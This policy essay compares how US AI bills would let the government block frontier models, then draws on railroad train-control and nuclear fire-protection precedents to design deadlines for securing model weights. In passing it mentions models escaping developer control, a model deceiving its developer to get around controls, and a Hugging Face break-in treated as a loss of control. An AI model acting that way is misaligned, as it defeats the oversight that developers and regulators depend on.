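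Anthropic's draft sets a still higher bar for blocking a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model on the market. Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order restricting a frontier model.

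The word "imminent" in the FRONTIER Act could make a more dangerous model harder to stop than a less dangerous one. Suppose one model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone kill ten million people, which is 1,000 expected deaths a year, and another will almost certainly cause 60 serious injuries next month. The first is far more dangerous, but the government would struggle to stop it and could probably stop the second. However, the Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so a lawyer could argue that only the risk has to be present and the disaster may be years away, though a judge might not agree.

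Both texts also put the burden of proof on the government, which may matter more than the number of deaths. In Karnofsky's grey zone, nobody can show that a model is safe or that it is dangerous, so a developer could not release the model if it had to prove safety, but could if the government had to prove danger. Anthropic once accepted the burden of proving safety in its own policy, but its draft bill would write into federal law that the government must prove danger.

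Some critics think even the FRONTIER Act's bar for government action is too high to be usable. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the bill, points out that developers would have to report several kinds of incident that involve no harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but that the government could "only act on large events." The break-in at Hugging Face would have been reportable as a loss of control. But to halt the models involved, the Secretary would have had to show that they posed a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and nothing close to that had happened.

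Anthropic's recent history supports a high bar for blocking models. In June 2026 the company suspended access to two of its models because of US export controls, and restored it on July 1 after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that the Trump administration had banned the company from the Pentagon in February. Anthropic therefore has good reason to want a judge to check the officials who can shut it down. If those officials had a loose power to block models, they could enforce it selectively against developers they dislike. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, was more critical, concluding that Anthropic is more worried about rules being enforced against itself than about the government's ability to enforce them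 against everyone.

Reactions to Anthropic's draft bill were mixed. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other laboratories had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He also warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit. Hashim says the draft has better provisions on company security and automated AI research. In The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models."

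Two days after the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was not precise enough. According to a Russian news report, *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов*, he also promised that the company would reassess the risk thresholds, clarify how the government could block a model and propose requirements for evaluators. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, attacked the draft from the other direction, according to the same report, saying its lower threshold for counting as a frontier model could burden much of Silicon Valley.

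A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing. The bill would probably not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, because the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

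Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build their successors. The published accounts of her outline mention no change to the bar for emergency orders. If the bar stays the same, states could enact a ban like the one New York dropped. The president, who has dismissed calls to slow AI, would still decide whether to sign the bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

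## Options between relaxing a standard and keeping it

When the European Union postponed the duties it had set for high-risk AI systems, it asked suppliers for nothing in the meantime. Lawmakers can instead attach conditions to a delay, or pair a duty companies can fulfill with a goal they cannot yet reach. For years, American regulators let railroads and nuclear plants operate without meeting safety rules, provided they met certain conditions. The railroads eventually complied with the rules, but many of the nuclear plants still had not after more than 25 years.

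### How the designs work

A legislature can set a legal minimum that everyone can meet and publish a higher level as the goal, as American drinking water law does and as Anthropic does with its two lists. Companies can then obey the law before they can reach the goal, and anyone can see the gap between the two. Nothing in this design raises the minimum over time, so for drinking water Congress ordered the EPA to review its limits at least every six years.

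Another option is to fix the required safety level but let the deadline move. Engineers then know what they have to build, and the only dispute is over when. Much depends on who can move the deadline. If only the legislature can, the whole industry tends to get an extension together, as Melnick complained. An agency that can extend the deadline for one company at a time can refuse extensions to companies that lag behind.

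A regulator can also keep a standard's level and compliance date, and exempt individual companies for a fixed period. In return, each company adopts interim protections and discloses its progress. If one company stops trying, it can lose its exemption while the others keep theirs. The regulator needs enough staff to judge every application and must be willing to refuse a renewal after years in which nothing went wrong.

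Where companies fear losing business to less careful rivals, a duty can be set to take effect only once it covers those rivals too. Treaties often work this way. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, and it came into force in January 1989. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named countries, and it is still not in force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Requiring every named country to ratify gives each one a veto. A threshold based on market share avoids this by letting a willing majority start. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made staying out expensive.

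This kind of duty starts at a reachable level and rises when rivals accept the same terms, which is the opposite of how Anthropic's old escape clause worked.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British regulators ask operators to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable," a phrase that builds on the test in the 1949 case about the miner's death. The phrase alone sets no upper limit on risk, so an operator could argue that a very dangerous activity was acceptable because making it safer would cost too much. In 1988, after the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the Health and Safety Executive published guidance that added a limit, and it later extended the approach to other industries.

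| Yearly risk of death for the person most exposed | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|
| Above about 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Bring the risk down or stop, whatever the cost |
| Between that limit and about 1 in a million | Take every measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes |
| Below about 1 in a million | Maintain ordinary precautions |

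In the middle band, an operator has to adopt a measure if

cost ≤ disproportion factor × value of the harm avoided

Suppose a new ventilation system would cut the yearly risk of death for 50 workers from 5 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and would last 20 years. It would prevent 50 × 20 × 0.0003 = 0.3 deaths on average. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million and requires operators to spend up to three times the value of the benefit, the operator must install the system if it costs up to £1.8 million. If the yearly risk were 2 in 1,000, the operator would have to reduce it below the limit or close, whatever the cost.

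The duty also tightens without new legislation, because a measure that costs too much today may become practicable when its price falls. But the limits are guidance, and the Health and Safety Executive may allow an activity above them to continue for exceptional reasons. Even the most dangerous British industries usually operate well below the limit for workers, so disputes are mostly about cost. Regulators generally accept that an operator has done enough if it follows established good practice, which lags if the whole industry does.

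### Train control

In September 2008 a commuter train and a freight train collided in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles, killing 25 people. A month later Congress ordered the main American railroads to install positive train control by December 31, 2015. The system tracks a train's position and speed, and brakes the train if it is about to hit another train, take a curve too fast, enter a work zone or pass through a switch left in the wrong position.

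Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, had put an early version of positive train control into service in Michigan in 2001. But many components of a national system did not exist, and one railroad's locomotives had to work with another's tracks. In a letter to the Senate, Squires (2015), the chief executive of the freight railroad Norfolk Southern, complained that Congress had chosen the deadline "without any analysis that it could be achieved." Some of the delay came from the government. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) issued its final rule in 2010 and amended it twice. Another agency stopped railroads from putting up radio antennas for 13 months while it worked out how to review their effect on historic sites. The FRA told Congress in 2012 that most railroads would be late. In 2013 Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, suggested that lawmakers let the FRA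 grant extensions, but Congress did not do so for two more years.

Squires also cited a government estimate that the system would cost 22 times as much as its safety benefits were worth. That is an argument against requiring train control at all, so extending the deadline would not address it.

On September 9, 2015, railroads threatened to comply with the deadline for positive train control by halting some or all service. Union Pacific told customers in its *Positive Train Control Update* (2015) that without an extension it would refuse shipments of gases that are toxic to inhale and end all passenger service on its lines by the end of the year. Squires wrote the same day that Norfolk Southern was considering similar steps, since only stopping would fully protect it from fines and from lawsuits after an accident. VRE (2015), a commuter railway in Virginia, warned that it would start planning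 to shut down from January 1 if Congress had not acted by November. The FRA's acting head had promised to enforce the deadline, but doing so would have risked much of the country's rail service.

Congress extended the deadline seven weeks after the railroads' threat. *Implementation of positive train control systems*, in the U.S. Code, gave every railroad until the end of 2018. A railroad could get up to 24 more months only if, by that deadline, it had installed all its equipment, acquired its radio frequencies, trained its staff, made enough progress with testing or operation, and certified in writing that it would finish by a set date. Each railroad also had to file a plan with yearly targets for equipment and training, and report its progress every year. The government had to publish the reports and could fine a railroad for missing its targets.

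The FRA used these powers, according to *Positive Train Control* (Fleming 2018), testimony on behalf of GAO. It warned railroads that had installed less than a certain share of their equipment. It raised that share from 50 percent at the end of 2016 to 90 percent in mid-2018, yet the number of railroads it warned fell from 17 to nine. It also fined railroads that missed the 2016 and 2017 milestones in their plans.

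Smaller railroads could qualify for an extension without running trains under the system in regular service if they met substitute criteria that the FRA approved. Sixteen told GAO they planned to do this, 12 of them on the basis of early laboratory or track testing. At the end of 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Statement on Positive Train Control Implementation*, only four of 41 railroads had finished and 33 had applied for more time. GAO reported in 2020 that, as of February, the FRA still considered eight railroads at risk of missing the final deadline.

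On December 29, 2020, two days before the deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was operating on all 57,536 miles of track where Congress required it. The government had contributed about $3.4 billion in grants and loans. Reyes (2018), the agency's chief counsel, had told Congress that the industry expected to spend more than $14 billion on the system.

The extra time also left passengers at risk. In December 2017 an Amtrak train in Washington State entered a curve at more than twice the speed limit and derailed, killing three people. The railroad had not yet switched on train control there.

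### Fire protection at nuclear plants

In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to electrical cables. The fire burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, over 600 of them important to safety, so operators could not monitor the reactor normally. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded in 1980 with detailed rules. A plant with two sets of cables and equipment for shutting down its reactor had to make sure that one fire could not destroy both. It could do this in three ways:

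1. keep the two sets more than 20 feet apart, with nothing flammable between them and with fire detectors and sprinklers;
2. put a barrier around one set that could withstand a fire for three hours;
3. use a one-hour barrier together with detectors and sprinklers.

Older plants often could not meet these rules without extensive rebuilding, because their builders had run the cables close together. The NRC let them apply for exemptions if they could show that other protection was as good. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008) counted about 900 exemptions since 1981. Many let staff respond to a fire by hand, for example by walking to a pump and stopping it, where the rules required a barrier. One site relied on 584 such actions.

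While they repaired equipment, plants also used temporary measures, mostly fire watches, in which employees patrol an area looking for smoke. The NRC wanted repairs done quickly but set no limit on how long a plant could rely on these measures. At one plant GAO visited, staff had kept up fire watches for more than five years without replacing faulty seals. The NRC had no central record of temporary measures, and it had stopped tracking exemptions in 2001. Its inspectors at the plants knew which measures were in place, but headquarters rarely reviewed that information.

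Some plants became noncompliant without changing anything. Many had wrapped cables in Thermo-Lag, a material that had passed its manufacturer's tests but failed later ones. In 1992 the NRC's inspector general found that the agency and the plants had accepted falsified results. Many plants then turned to manual actions and fire watches. The NRC took more than ten years to test another common wrap, Hemyc, thoroughly and tell plants to fix it.

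Industry officials told GAO that plants could not meet another NRC requirement, which was to plan for several short circuits happening at once in a fire. These short circuits can start or stop equipment unexpectedly, and tests in 2001 showed that several could happen together. A set of 600 cables has 179,700 possible pairs and nearly 36 million possible groups of three, so no plant could study every combination. The NRC had suspended enforcement on these short circuits in 1998, and the suspension was still in place ten years later.

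In 2004 the NRC offered a voluntary alternative, known as the risk-informed approach, in which a plant estimates the danger in each area. In simplified form, the yearly risk from a room is

risk = chance of a fire × chance that the fire protection fails × chance that the damage leads to a reactor accident

Suppose one room has a fire every 100 years, its protection fails one time in ten, and the lost cables then lead to an accident one time in 100. The risk is 1 in 100,000 a year. In another room with the same protection, fires are ten times rarer and the damage is ten times less likely to lead to an accident, so the risk is 1 in 10 million a year. Both rooms might break the 20-foot rule, but the plant should spend its money on the first. Ranking risks this way also makes the short-circuit problem manageable, because engineers can concentrate on the cables that matter most.

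By May 2008 the operators of 46 of the country's 104 reactors had said they would switch. Others worried about the cost, which operators of the pilot sites put at $5 million to $10 million per site, and about official fire models, which they thought exaggerated the danger. Independent experts worried that the fire risk estimates rested on few real fires and could omit unforeseen scenarios. They also warned that regulators would find the new approach harder to review and enforce. Breger and Sapper make a similar point about workplace safety in *Breach of Faith* (2024). An inspector can check the height of a fire extinguisher with a tape measure, but rules that set goals often use criteria so subjective that employers cannot tell what they must do.

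GAO did not find that the exemptions had led to a disaster. Plants reported 125 fires from 1995 to 2007, and according to the NRC none threatened a safe shutdown. Many exemptions may have been reasonable, since the NRC believed that strict compliance would add little safety at some older plants. But serious fires are rare, so 13 years without one is limited evidence that the protection would have worked. GAO's main objection was that the NRC lacked the records to judge whether it would.

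### Why one extension ended

GAO recommended that the NRC create a central database, limit how long plants could rely on temporary measures, determine which fire wraps worked, and set a date for guidelines on short circuits. Klein (2008), the commission's chairman, told Congress that December that staff were acting on all four. The railroad law already had similar provisions for most of these, with a final deadline, published progress and counts of installed equipment. It also penalized railroads for missing individual steps, while the NRC had only warned plants that slow repairs might lead to enforcement.

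A final date is not enough on its own. The 2008 railroad law set one, and nearly every railroad missed it. By 2015 the railroads could plausibly threaten to stop service because they were all late, as the carmakers had been in the early 1970s. The yearly reports made it easier for the FRA to treat the railroads separately, so it could press the nine that were furthest behind in mid-2018 without threatening the rest.

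The main pressure on railroads was probably the risk of losing the right to an extension, a much larger threat than the fines. A railroad that lost that right would have been operating illegally from January 2019. AASHTO Journal's *FRA Puts More Pressure on Railroads to Comply with PTC Requirements* gives the fine as $27,904 per violation. If a railroad could borrow at 5 percent, putting off $100 million of work for a year would save it about $5 million, roughly the cost of 180 such fines.

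The nuclear case also offers some evidence about deadlines. In 2006 the NRC gave plants until March 2009 to deal with manual actions it had not approved. Most of the plants GAO visited planned to apply for an exemption or switch to the risk-informed approach, because rebuilding would take too many resources. So the deadline mostly settled the plants' legal status and did not change their cables. In 2009 the NRC also gave plants that stayed under the old rules about three years to find and fix problems with multiple short circuits before it resumed enforcement.

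Other differences between the two cases may explain much of the result. Railroads were adding new equipment, while old nuclear plants would have had to move cables through finished buildings. The government helped pay for train control. The largest railroads had also begun work on at least half of their locomotives by 2015, so the second deadline was realistic, unlike the first. If the technology is still missing at the final deadline, a legislature will probably face the same threat again.

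Permanent exemptions can also be justified. If an old plant's own arrangements make it as safe as the rule would, there is no reason to rebuild it. A measure described as temporary is a problem, however, when it has no end date.

### Protecting model weights against states

Suppose Congress decided that any model able to automate AI research needs Security Level 5, RAND's level for resisting attacks by the most capable states. Frontier developers are reportedly at or just below Level 3. The table illustrates, with invented dates and triggers, how each design could handle the gap.

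| Design | What binds now | What the government publishes as needed | Who checks | What happens on failure | Arguments it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor and goal | Level 3 | Level 5 | Government inspectors | Fines, then a halt to new training; no penalty for missing Level 5 | Unfairness, selective enforcement, false reassurance |
| Fixed level, movable date | A filed plan, with Level 5 due in 2030 | Level 5 | An agency that can move the date if the technology is missing | No training of covered models after the final date | Unfairness, the need to force invention, false reassurance |
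| Exemption with conditions | Level 3 and dated steps toward Level 5 | Level 5 and each developer's progress | Inspectors who run their own attacks | Fines for missed steps, then loss of the exemption and a halt | Unfairness, selective enforcement, the need to force invention, false reassurance |
| Duty tied to competitors | Level 3, rising to Level 5 once the rule covers 90 percent of frontier computing power | Level 5 and the trigger | The agency and its foreign counterparts | The same penalties for every developer | Competitive disadvantage, false reassurance |
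| As low as reasonably practicable, with a limit | Every measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate, and at least Level 4 for covered models | The limit and the remaining risk | A regulator that reviews each safety case | An order to improve, or a halt below Level 4 | Unfairness, the need for steady improvement |

Interim protection matters more for model weights than it did for the railroads. A train that runs safely for three years without the system has harmed nobody, and the danger largely passes once the system is on. But a thief who copies the weights during a three-year delay keeps them even after security improves. A movable date would therefore be a poor choice without interim protection.

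The floor-and-goal design could start soonest, given RAND's one-year estimate for Level 3, but it gives developers little reason to go beyond the floor. Congress could set dates for raising the floor to Level 4 and then Level 5, which would make the design closely resemble an exemption with conditions.

An exemption would depend on good progress reports, which are harder to design for security than for railroads because attackers could use a published list of missing controls to find weak points. The railroad law let the government leave security-sensitive details out of the published reports, and a security agency could similarly publish only totals. Inspectors would have to try to steal the weights themselves, as security testers do, and not just count installed controls. Plants had installed Thermo-Lag and could show test results for it, yet it did not work. Each temporary measure would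 also need an expiry date. Having employees watch network logs could become as permanent as the fire watches, since it costs less than rebuilding the network.

Tying the duty to competitors makes more sense for weights than for many other hazards, because a spy can choose the least protected company. Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and each has a 30 percent chance of losing its weights to a state in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

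1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

If one of three developers cuts its risk of theft to 5 percent while the other two stay at 30 percent, the chance that at least one loses its weights falls only to 1 − 0.95 × 0.7² ≈ 0.53. If all three cut their risk to 5 percent, it falls to 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14. A spy who fails at one company may try the next, so acting alone could achieve even less. This gives developers a reason to want a common rule, but it is a weaker reason to wait for foreign rivals. Congress can bind all American developers at once, and a trigger that depended on Chinese companies could leave the weights at Level 3 for years.

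The British approach depends on an estimate of the risk. Suppose a theft would do $10 billion of harm and the regulator uses a disproportion factor of ten. If a measure lowers the yearly chance of theft by 0.1 percentage points, a developer would have to spend up to $100 million a year on it. If it lowers the chance by five points, the developer would have to spend up to $5 billion a year. Experts disagree widely about what would stop the strongest states, so both estimates might be defensible. Much would then depend on the upper limit, which doesn't require weighing costs. If Congress set that limit at Level 5, the training of covered models would stop. A limit at Level 3 would add little to the floor.

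Under any of these designs, developers could threaten to stop serving customers, as the railroads did. The railroads' threat worked because the 2015 deadline applied to trains that people already relied on. If a security rule halted only new training, existing models would stay available and the threat would be much weaker. But the weights of those models would stay only as secure as they already were, unless Congress also set a separate, achievable deadline for securing them.
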